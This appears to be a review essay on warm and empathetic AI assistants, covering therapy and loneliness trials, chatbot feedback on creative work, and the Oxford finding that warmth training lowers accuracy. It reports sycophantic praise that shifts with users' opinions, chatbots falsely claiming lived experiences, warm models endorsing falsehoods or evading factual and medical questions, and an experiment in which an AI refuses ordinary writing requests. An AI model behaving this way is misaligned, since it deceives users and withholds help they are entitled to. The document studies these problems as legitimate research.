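The most encouraging results come from chatbots built for therapy. *The Digital Mirror* and *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* describe a trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on a large language model, that Heinz and colleagues published in 2025. The trial included 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while others stayed on a waiting list. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that eating disorder symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot's users, both at four weeks and at the eight-week follow-up.

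A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it go without the chatbot's therapeutic exercises, but also without its attention, its friendly tone and the hope that comes with starting a treatment. Any of these might explain the difference. More than 70 specialists helped develop Therabot and trained it to deliver established treatments. Its manner may have kept people talking long enough for the treatment to work, but this design cannot test that. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* therefore calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with another active form of help.

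Older therapy chatbots have a similar record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies of programs that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depression fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In the earliest randomised trial, college students used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks, while a comparison group received only written information. The groups differed moderately in depression (about d = 0.44) but not clearly in anxiety. We can infer little from these results about a general assistant that is merely sympathetic, because Woebot's users were also learning techniques.

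Warmth is a more obvious remedy for loneliness, since a lonely person presumably needs friendly company more than technique. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe the earlier evidence as conflicting. Some researchers had found that social behaviour from an AI was unfulfilling, while others, including De Freitas and colleagues in 2025, had found that people respond to it in meaningful ways. Most experiments were too short to show whether a pleasant conversation makes anyone less lonely two weeks later.

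A trial at the University of British Columbia tested whether texting with a supportive chatbot could ease students' loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and her co-authors recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people are far from old friends and have yet to make new ones. For two weeks, students in one group each texted every day with another first-year student they did not know. A second group texted with Sam, a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in. A third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Everyone completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before and after.

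Loneliness fell only among students who texted another student, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the one-sentence journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this daily relief did not make them less lonely over time.

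Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. If loneliness fell in proportion to the warmth a person receives, Sam's group should have improved most. Li suspects that Sam's group lacked a chance to give something back. This fits the messages, in which students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can also invite you to a study group, and that a third of the students in the human group swapped contact details when the trial ended.

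The comparison gave the paired students a slight advantage over the chatbot, because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Few of the students were severely lonely, and they had many chances to meet people on campus. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks a chatbot could do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly. The trial had no cold version of Sam, so it cannot show whether Sam's warmth produced the daily relief or whether any chatbot would have.

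Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push its replies in a chosen direction. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the push, and a negative number reverses it. They made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to intensely sociable. They called the sociable end "relationship-seeking", which covers more than warmth because the model also joked, simulated emotions, disclosed things about itself and even claimed to have lived through experiences.

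The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot could access their earlier conversations. People who talked to the more sociable versions scored about 10 points higher out of 100 on how understood they felt. Their mood after a conversation was also 2.5 points better, though this benefit faded over the weeks.

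After a month, the sociable versions had made no measurable difference to people's health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, and the sociable and unsociable versions differed on it by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. A difference larger than 0.05, a quarter of what is conventionally called a small effect, is therefore unlikely. A second score, for loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04, which could easily be chance. The sociable versions did leave people sadder when conversations ended. Everyone felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the sociable versions.

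Surprisingly, discussing emotional matters left people in slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than discussing policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group did no worse than these people and the policy group did better, so the researchers suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

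This is the best evidence on whether a warmer manner leaves people better off, and it is discouraging. But the participants were a cross-section of the public, most of whom had no particular distress to relieve, and they talked to the chatbot on a schedule. A brief lift in mood might matter a good deal to someone who opens an assistant late at night after a terrible day, even if a questionnaire a month later showed no trace of it. The "relationship-seeking" manner also combines behaviors that may have different effects, such as listening kindly and inventing a childhood for itself.

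### Whether comfort needs someone who feels

Some critics would object to warm assistants even if they worked better. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. Listening to a friend's troubles takes time and emotional energy that a person could use elsewhere, so a friend who listens shows you that you matter to them. A chatbot's reply takes no such effort, and anyone who typed the same words would get something similar, so the reply cannot show the recipient that they matter to anyone.

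A related complaint is that the sympathy is dishonest. An assistant that writes "I'm so sorry" appears to report a feeling, and most researchers in this dispute assume it has no feelings. Wenger and colleagues trace the charge of deception to *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, a 2024 article by Shteynberg and colleagues.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, reply that we should ask how the expressions make people feel. They acknowledge serious pitfalls but point out that an AI can simulate empathy without some of the biases that can lead people to sympathise more readily with some sufferers than with others. Defenders of this view add that a chatbot doesn't tire of a long story and is available to people who have no one else. They see little point in calling the comfort fake if an unhappy person feels comforted.

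Both camps have tested their ideas. In the experiments by Rubin, Perry and colleagues, the same words comforted people less when they seemed to come from a machine. Inzlicht and Cameron worked with Wenger on the card experiments, which also tested Perry's point about effort. Participants did feel more heard when they thought a reply had taken effort, especially if a person had written it. But they thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers.

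Wenger and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that people see human empathy as more effortful. It also shows that ordinary human replies often look careless. But Perry's argument is about what a helper actually gives up, and the AI gave up nothing. If users feel cared for partly because they imagine effort that nobody made, their comfort depends on a mistake, which is close to what the critics mean by deception. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found the question odd and answered as if the AI were a person.

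The charge of deception is stronger against some kinds of warmth than others. "That sounds exhausting" describes the user's situation and can be true whoever writes it, but a chatbot's claim to have been through the same thing is false. "I'm so sorry" is less clear-cut, since people also write it to strangers as a courtesy, without strong feeling. Telling users that they are talking to an AI helps but may not be enough. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, yet a month with the sociable versions made them about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI systems are really conscious, though most still thought they are not.

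People who know that sympathy comes from an AI still report feeling better, which makes it harder to claim that the sympathy is worthless. A more modest version of Perry's argument fits the evidence well. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" empathy from "thick" empathy. Ong draws a similar contrast, saying that empathy between people builds a relationship, so each can turn to the other for help later. Comforting words from an AI or a person may bring relief, but only a person can later ask for comfort in return. The first-year students who texted each other could do so, and a third of them left with a way to stay in touch.

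How much this counts against a warm assistant depends on what the user would otherwise have done. The person who lost a job may have missed a more useful conversation if they spent an hour with a chatbot instead of ringing a friend. But if they had nobody to ring, they would have spent the evening alone, and even the journal in the British Columbia trial did less for a bad mood than Sam did.

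## What encouragement does in creative work

An unhappy user may only want to feel better, but a writer who shares a draft usually wants a better story as well. Encouragement could help by keeping the writer working, or it could hide the story's flaws. OpenAI (2026) reports that some ChatGPT subscribers thought a warm assistant helped and said they needed GPT-4o to come up with creative ideas.

### Having ideas and choosing among them

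Creative work involves two tasks that need different habits. A novelist has to come up with possibilities, such as what the heroine might be hiding or where the book might open, and then judge them, keep a few and make them fit together. Psychologists call the first task divergent thinking and the second convergent thinking. Most writers switch between the two many times in one book. Harsh judgement helps with choosing, but it can stop the flow of ideas, because a new idea nearly always has a flaw and a discouraged writer may drop it before finding out whether the flaw matters.

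The advertising executive Alex Osborn designed brainstorming to reduce people's fear of being judged. Its rules ask a group for as many ideas as possible and forbid criticism. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1995 experiment by Camacho and Paulus that suggests the fear is real. Groups of people who were anxious about social interaction did worse at brainstorming than groups of calmer people, but anxiety made no difference when people worked alone. If that is right, a writer using a chatbot may benefit more from having no audience than from the chatbot's compliments.

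Psychologists also expect people who believe in their creative ability to persist longer when the work goes badly. Encouragement might therefore help indirectly, by raising a writer's confidence. But confidence also comes from doing good work, so a link between confidence and persistence would not show that a chatbot's compliments produce either. The evidence on AI and confidence is limited. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) reports that people with full AI help averaged 82 on a measure of confidence in their writing, compared with 62 for those without AI. However, the pilot had 13 participants, and only two of them worked without AI. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that AI can support creative confidence in exploratory learning but can lower it when people adopt its suggestions uncritically.

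### Brainstorming with and without criticism

Nemeth and colleagues tested Osborn's rule by reversing it. At the University of California, Berkeley, they gave 52 groups of five women 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area. One member of each group wrote down the ideas while the other four talked. Some groups received no further instructions. The researchers told the brainstorming groups that freewheeling was welcome and that they should not criticise anyone's ideas. They also encouraged the debate groups to freewheel, but told them to "debate and even criticize" each other's ideas. Afterwards, each person privately wrote down any new ideas or ones they had held back. The researchers then repeated the experiment in Paris with 39 groups, most of them also all female.

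| Both countries combined | No extra instructions | Brainstorming | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group during the discussion | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| Total ideas per person | 5.79 | 6.85 | 7.44 |

Debate groups clearly did better than groups without extra instructions. During the discussion, they produced about two more ideas than the brainstorming groups, a difference that could be chance. They reliably beat the brainstorming groups only on the total per person, which is a quarter of the group's ideas plus the ideas the person wrote down afterwards.

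In this experiment, permission to criticise did not stop people from having ideas, and may have helped a little. People often cite it as proof that criticism makes groups more creative, which is a broader claim than it supports. The researchers counted ideas without rating their quality, and they varied the instructions rather than the criticism itself, so some debate groups may have been gentle.

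Nemeth and colleagues suggest that openly permitting criticism may make it feel less personal, but they prefer the explanation that competing ideas stimulate thought. They limit this claim to authentic disagreement. In other experiments by Nemeth, people who played devil's advocate stimulated less creative thinking than people who really disagreed. A chatbot told to object to everything seems closer to the devil's advocate.

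A later field experiment with 100 group brainstorming sessions, reported in *Cooperative Criticism*, found that criticism encouraged creativity in cooperative groups and reduced it in competitive ones. In the competitive groups, criticism led to fewer ideas and lower creativity ratings from judges, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*. In a follow-up study using a labour negotiation, the setting mattered even when the criticism was worded the same way. A novelist isn't competing with a chatbot, so the chatbot's objections may be easier to accept than a workshop rival's. But the novelist still has to believe that the objections serve the book, and a friendly tone could help with that.

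### How chatbots judge a draft

Chatbots seem to give too much praise and to let the user's hopes influence their verdicts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. If the remark had no effect, the feedback would be more positive with it in around 50% of the comparisons that were not ties. The figure was 95% when the user said they really liked the work, 2% when they said they really disliked it, and about 80% when they claimed to have written it. Instructing the model to be objective lowered the figure for liking the work to 65%.

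Teachers give praise more selectively than AI models do. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three models with university instructors and found praise in 78% to 87% of the models' feedback and 64% of the instructors'. The difference was larger for the weakest answers, which the models praised about half the time and the instructors less than a quarter of the time. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026), every model included praise in all 35 pieces of feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example from a statistics exam in which the model wrote "Good work" and then reminded the student that an answer must address every part of the question. Praise like this may do little harm, but it can distract from the correction and gives the student no idea what was good.

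People also give praise that isn't an assessment. One human comment on a student essay read "I love that you stay in contact with the library. This is so cute." Judges marked it down, but *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) points out that such praise serves a relational purpose. A student who knows the teacher can probably tell a friendly remark from a judgment of the essay, but this is harder with a chatbot that sounds pleased about everything.

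Models have made similar mistakes with stories, where standards are less clear than in coursework. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) took 326 short stories and damaged copies of them by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the text into German and back ten times. In one damaged copy, a family's holiday photograph becomes their favourite before a stranger has agreed to take it. The researchers asked eight models for feedback and told them to call a story perfect if they found no problems. About half the stories that Gemini 1.5 Pro called perfect were damaged copies, and the other models did worse on this measure. The better models' suggestions were mostly sound but often missed the biggest problem.

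Those models are now old, and newer ones may read more carefully. But *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) still describes feedback from language models as often generic and prone to miss the most important fault. In its example, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner and keep it when they cannot find one. One model's feedback was that it was unclear why they would advertise if they meant to keep the dog. A writer who took this seriously would spend time explaining something any reader already understands. A critical reply can therefore be as careless as a flattering one. Stahl and her co-authors trained models to name the main problem, refer to the particular story and suggest usable changes. The usable suggestions did most to make the feedback constructive.

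Asking a chatbot to judge chatbot-written text is even riskier. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge gave every AI-written story perfect scores for originality and creativity. If a writer has an assistant rewrite a dull chapter and then asks whether it is better, the assistant will probably say yes.

### Whether praise for a story can be wrong

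A defender of warm assistants might reply that taste has no right answer, so calling a story wonderful cannot be inaccurate. Results from Rashkin and colleagues partly support this. They had three people assess each piece of feedback, who barely agreed on whether a story was perfect as it stood (agreement of 0.15 out of a possible 1). They agreed more on whether following the suggestions would improve the story (0.40) and on whether the suggestions were specific to it (0.61).

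But feedback usually includes claims the writer can check, as well as general praise like "this story is wonderful." "Readers will race through this chapter" is a prediction, and the writer can test it by asking five people to mark where they got bored. "Agents want first novels of this length" is a claim about the market, which the writer can compare with agents' guidelines. "The timeline works" is false if the heroine turns 30 in March and 29 in May.

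Readers' tastes are somewhat predictable. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, each labelled with the story people preferred. The models' judgements of new stories matched those of people in an online study. Many good novels would be unpopular on Reddit, so these preferences don't measure literary merit. But an assistant can still be wrong when it tells a writer that readers will love a story.

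Taste also doesn't justify feedback that changes with the user's remarks. A poem is no better because the user says they like it, so if an assistant then praises it more, the extra praise is a response to the user and gives them no information about the poem.

### Whether an encouraging partner improves the work

Most experiments on creativity, like those on emotional support, compare people who have an AI with people who don't, rather than varying the AI's manner. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that experiments may exaggerate this similarity when they allow only one way of using AI. It reports two randomised trials that rewarded half of the participants for quality and half for originality.

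People's sense of ownership over their work may depend on whether the AI produces the work or comments on it. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less authentic and less motivated when they did creative work with AI than when they worked alone, and they rated the AI-assisted work as less creative. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found no sign that AI feedback reduced 51 peer reviewers' sense of ownership of their reviews. Reviewing isn't art, but the difference makes sense because someone who receives comments still does the writing. *Artly* (2026) makes a similar case for AI feedback to artists and notes that researchers have studied it far less than AI generation. None of these studies varied how encouraging the AI was.

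In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 224 university students write a short plot for a science-fiction film, discuss ideas in a group of three for ten minutes, and then write another plot alone. Some groups were all human. In others, the third member was secretly an AI, which either affirmed and built on people's ideas or challenged them. Most students did not notice the AI.

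In 38% of groups with the challenging AI, someone proposed an idea, someone challenged it, and the group later combined ideas into one proposal, compared with 12% of groups with the supportive AI. But the students' own plots became no more creative with either AI than in all-human groups, at least on a computer measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning. Students with the challenging AI were less satisfied and felt less safe taking risks in the group. If we compare a random student from each AI condition, the one with the supportive AI is more likely to feel safer, by a margin of 43 percentage points. Students with the supportive AI felt no safer than those in all-human groups, so the challenging AI seems to have made students feel less safe, rather than the supportive AI making them feel safer.

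*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found much the same with a more practical task. In one experiment, 198 people each wrote two complaint emails and revised them after feedback from an objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic assistant. An AI grader rated the revised emails about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ reliably between assistants. People added about 15 words on average after feedback from the objective assistant, which was more critical, and about 7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one. A complaint about noisy neighbours leaves little room for invention, however, so a novelist may gain more from criticism.

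Both experiments changed agreement along with tone, so neither can show what a friendly manner does by itself. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) comes closer because it tested adding an AI-written positive summary to critical feedback from peers. When people explained what had influenced their revisions, about 41% of their reasons concerned the fairness and quality of the feedback when it included the summary, compared with 13% when it didn't. They hardly ever mentioned tone. Perhaps the kind words made the criticism seem fairer without people noticing why.

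The substance of feedback can also affect results. *VizCrit* (2026) gave 36 novice designers textbook principles, pointers to problems, or concrete solutions, but did not vary the tone. The solutions led to better designs and made people feel more creative, though the researchers suspect that this feeling was inflated.

There is little evidence that either an encouraging or a challenging AI improves creative work. The experiments so far are too short to test the best argument for encouragement, which is that it persuades people to write a second draft instead of giving up.

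### Three roles for an AI that says no

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked writers directly about tone while testing whether an AI that refused ordinary requests could make writers think about how much they relied on it. The 22 creative writers were aged 20 to 33 and had between six months and 23 years of experience. Each brought requests from their own unfinished work, one each for planning, writing and revising.

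The writers saw GPT-4o's normal answers, then saw it refuse each request in six ways. One refusal was plain, one came after a question about the writer's motives, and the others were humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical. Each came with an explanation and three alternatives. When one writer asked for outlines that would connect two passages, the inspirational refusal began "I'm proud of your drive to deepen your craft", while the critical one accused the writer of "narrative laziness".

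The writers' reactions depended partly on what they wanted the AI to be:

- **An objective tool.** These writers preferred neutral, direct language. They found encouragement and figures of speech unnecessary, and felt that a mere tool had no business scolding them.
- **An empathetic collaborator.** These writers wanted something like a caring friend. They took encouragement and questions as signs of care, and disliked personal criticism. Some even found it caring when the AI explained why a writer shouldn't ask it for such help.
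- **A provocateur.** These writers liked confrontation. Being called lazy made them want to prove the AI wrong, as a doubting friend might.

Some people wanted the AI to be a collaborator while their ideas were still unclear but saw the value of a provocateur at other stages. One feared giving up more easily if the AI refused at the beginning. Others welcomed an early refusal because it reminded them to look elsewhere for material, for example by visiting a place where a character might live.

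The study varied tone more directly than most, but it recorded reactions and did not test whether anyone wrote better afterwards. It also cannot show how common each preference is. Still, it suggests that there is probably no single best tone for all writers, and that the choice of tone should depend partly on the stage of the work.

### One weak chapter at three stages

Suppose a novelist is writing about a woman named Mara, who returns to the fishing town where her brother drowned. The first chapter ends with the police pulling a car out of the harbour. The second is 25 pages about Mara's childhood, and it is weak because the story stops just as readers want to know who was in the car.

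At the idea stage, the novelist has only a plan for the second chapter and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant can give useful encouragement by picking out something to develop: "The drowned brother gives Mara a reason to avoid the harbour. What else would she avoid?" It can give useful criticism by suggesting another possibility: "Readers may be impatient to hear about the car. Could she remember her childhood in pieces while the police question her?" If the assistant just calls the plan brilliant, the novelist might write 25 pages that later have to be cut, and if it calls the plan a cliché, the novelist might drop the brother, who is the best thing in it.

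Once there is a draft, praise should tell the novelist what to keep. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a writing tool designed to praise particular achievements and combine the praise with criticism, partly to avoid sycophancy. For Mara's chapter, the praise might be "She counts the boats every night, which shows her fear without naming it." The criticism should then start with the main problem and suggest a remedy, leaving comments on commas for later: "The car disappears from the story for 25 pages. You could cut the school scenes and bring the police back by the tenth page."

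Users may need to tell assistants which stage the work has reached. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) found that a teacher significantly changed the frequency of five kinds of comment between drafts. The best of six models did so for three kinds, and some did so for none.

The novelist has revised the chapter and wants to send the book to an agent tomorrow. Encouragement is useful here if it is accurate about how much work remains, as in "The new police scene works. The school scenes still slow the chapter down, but you could probably fix them in a few days." The assistant should also give a clear answer about whether to submit, such as "I would wait. Many agents ask for only the opening chapters, so this one matters a great deal." It should add that it doesn't know this agent's taste and that a reader new to the book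 could say where their attention drifted. A novelist who wants a collaborator may prefer to hear the encouragement first, and one who wants a tool may prefer only the verdict, but both need to know about the school scenes before submitting.

If the novelist sent the book to the agent this morning, criticism of the chapter can wait, and the novelist might be better off starting the next book.

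## What warmth costs in accuracy

Accuracy matters more when a parent asks a chatbot whether a child's fever needs a doctor tonight than when a novelist asks for an opinion on a chapter. The main evidence on whether warmth makes chatbots less reliable comes from an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, published in Nature in April 2026. They made five language models warmer, and all five became less accurate. The average loss was smaller than many headlines suggested, and another team has since questioned how much of it came from warmth.

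### How the experiment worked

The researchers sampled 1,617 real conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. They balanced the sample so that no type of request, such as creative writing or technical help, would dominate. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend. They told it to use informal language and an inclusive "we", reassure the user and acknowledge the user's feelings, but leave the facts unchanged. To check that it had done so, they compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

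They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o itself, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used a program that estimates how much more likely a text is to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions from four published tests: 500 on trivia, 500 on common falsehoods, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The medical questions came from exams, so the researchers reworded them as a relative might ask, changing "a 15-year-old boy" to "my brother, a 15-year-old". In other versions, the user also mentioned their mood, expressed closeness to the chatbot or admiration for it, said how much the answer mattered, or suggested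 a wrong answer.

GPT-4o marked the nearly 440,000 replies. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint of the same study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report that two of them marked 235 replies by hand as a check. One agreed with GPT-4o on 90% of those replies and the other on 86%.

### What the warm models got wrong

The original models got between 4% and 35% of plain questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between the models and tests, the researchers put the average increase at 7.43 points. The gap changed with what else the user said:

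| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| Question plus admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Question plus sadness | 11.9 |
| Question plus a wrong answer the user believes | 11.0 |
| Question plus a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In this analysis, warmth raised error rates by 11 points when users stated a wrong belief and by 7.6 points when they stated no belief. The wrong belief therefore added about 3.4 points, so most of the 11-point increase is not extra agreement with the user.

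The effect of sadness varied by model. According to the preprint, sadness widened the gap from 0.3 points to 13.0 for Llama-8B, from 4.8 to 11.5 for Llama-70B and from 9.7 to 20.8 for Qwen-32B. But the gap narrowed from 15.1 to 9.2 for Mistral-Small and from 4.1 to 2.3 for GPT-4o. Warmth training therefore made three of the five models particularly unreliable with sad users, but not GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five.

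Some of the wrong answers endorsed a falsehood outright. When a user suggested that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, one warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and cited declassified documents in support. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, another described coughing as a fascinating way to get relief during a heart attack.

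Other answers were evasive. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, a warm model answered that there were "lots of differing opinions", while the original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm reply sounds impartial, so a user who wanted neutrality might have trusted it more than the correct one.

### Seven points, thirty points and 30%

In the preprint, the original models got an average of about 187 out of 1,000 plain questions wrong. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher, which means about 74 more wrong answers, or 261 in total. The worst result came from the warm version of Qwen-32B, which got more than half of the questions wrong when the user was sad and also believed a wrong answer.

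| | Average model, plain question | Qwen-32B, sad user with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000, original version | 187 | 232 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000, warm version | 261 | 507 |
| Increase in error rate | 7.4 points | 27.5 points |
| Increase as a share of the original errors | 40% | 119% |
| Fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy | 9% | 36% |

The abstract of the Nature article gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, a range that doesn't include the study's average. That range seems to describe the worse results. In the preprint's breakdown by model and type of message, the increases run from 0.25 to 27.5 points. About a third of them are 10 points or more, and nearly all of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. All the increases above 20 points come from Qwen-32B.

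In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported these percentage points as percentages, writing that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate" and made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The first figure is roughly right for the worst case, but the average fall in accuracy was nearer 9%. The second, taken literally, is too low. The Nature article puts the average relative increase in errors at about 60%. This is higher than the 40% in the table because it averages the relative increases of the four tests, and a test with few errors to begin with can show a very large one. For example, an increase from 40 to 94 wrong answers per 1,000 is only 5.4 percentage points, but it more than doubles the errors.

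Press coverage and a research review have repeated the larger numbers. The news page of the Synthetic Society Lab, the researchers' group at Oxford, lists a Telegraph article with the line "up to 30 per cent less accurate". Cherwell's *Oxford study warns 'friendly' AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* wrongly reported that errors rose by 10 to 30 points for every model and every task. Even the research review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gives 10 to 30 points as the general result. The best single number for a plain question is 7 points, though it could be much higher or lower for a particular model.

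### Other possible causes of the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone. The Oxford researchers therefore tested several other explanations.

On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and a set of mathematics problems, the warm versions did about as well as the originals. The exception was Llama-8B, the smallest model, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on the knowledge test. For the other four, the results rule out a large general loss of knowledge or reasoning from the training. A company could therefore make its assistant less accurate in conversation and see no sign of it in standard tests.

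Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that stop a model from answering harmful requests, and a model with weaker safeguards might repeat conspiracy theories more readily. But both versions refused a standard set of harmful requests at similar rates. Qwen-32B, for instance, refused 99.0% of them before the training and 98.7% after. Weakened safeguards are therefore unlikely to have caused the errors.

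The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and a short reply may leave out the correct answer. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference would account for just under half a point. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 6.99 points to the error rate, down from 7.43, so length alone explains little of the effect. However, the adjustment counts all characters equally, and much of a warm reply may be sympathy.

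In the most informative control, the researchers had the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style, then fine-tuned Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on them. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed about as accurate as before, and Llama-70B improved somewhat. These cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations does not in itself reduce accuracy.

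The cold versions also help address the concern that GPT-4o may have altered facts when it made the replies warmer, which a check of 50 replies out of 3,667 could easily have missed. According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any false facts that GPT-4o had added would probably have remained in the cold replies, and training on those did little or no harm. This argument doesn't cover subtler changes. If GPT-4o softened firm warnings to make them more comforting, the cold rewriting may have made them firm again, so that only the warm models were trained on the vaguer warnings.

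Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt, without any fine-tuning. This often increased errors, but by less than fine-tuning did. In the preprint, Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions fell by 4 points, while Llama-70B's rose by 4. When the user stated a wrong belief, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 9 points and Llama-70B's hardly changed. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy without fine-tuning, but it doesn't always.

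### How far the result applies to real assistants

All five models date from 2024. Their training was also much simpler than a large company's, because the models only imitated warm replies and nothing rewarded correct answers. A company that trains for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the loss. The researchers accept that possibility, but expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs.

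The researchers also note that their tests may overstate the risk if people rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. Chatterji and colleagues found that only a small share of ChatGPT messages are personal, though they would probably have counted a frightened question about a medicine as a health message. The main result depends little on how common sad messages are, because the warm models' error rate was 7 percentage points higher even on questions with no emotion in them.

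Sad messages may also affect the accuracy of models that haven't been made warmer, but usually only slightly. In the preprint, sadness lowered the original models' average accuracy by less than a point. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that adding emotional statements to prompts changed accuracy by less than 2%.

### The case that warmth is not to blame

The Oxford study included cold models, but it had no model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on it. One copy of each model was trained on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites.

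Across the three models and the tests of trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, accuracy fell by about 6 points on average whether the models were trained on the original replies or the warm ones. This suggests that warmth did not cause the drop. Shi and colleagues argue that the models lost some of their earlier skill because they were trained on long, varied conversations and then tested on single questions.

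This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why Oxford's cold models stayed accurate. Model size may be part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with about 8 billion weights, while the cold models were much larger, and the only Oxford model that lost general knowledge was the one with about 8 billion weights. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), by another team, also found a modest fall in general knowledge in every model trained to be empathetic. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as Oxford, which gave their models more opportunity to lose knowledge.

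The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and common falsehoods, so a model could not evade the question as the warm model did with the moon landings. Their sycophancy test could hardly have shown any harm from warmth, because the models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time even before the training.

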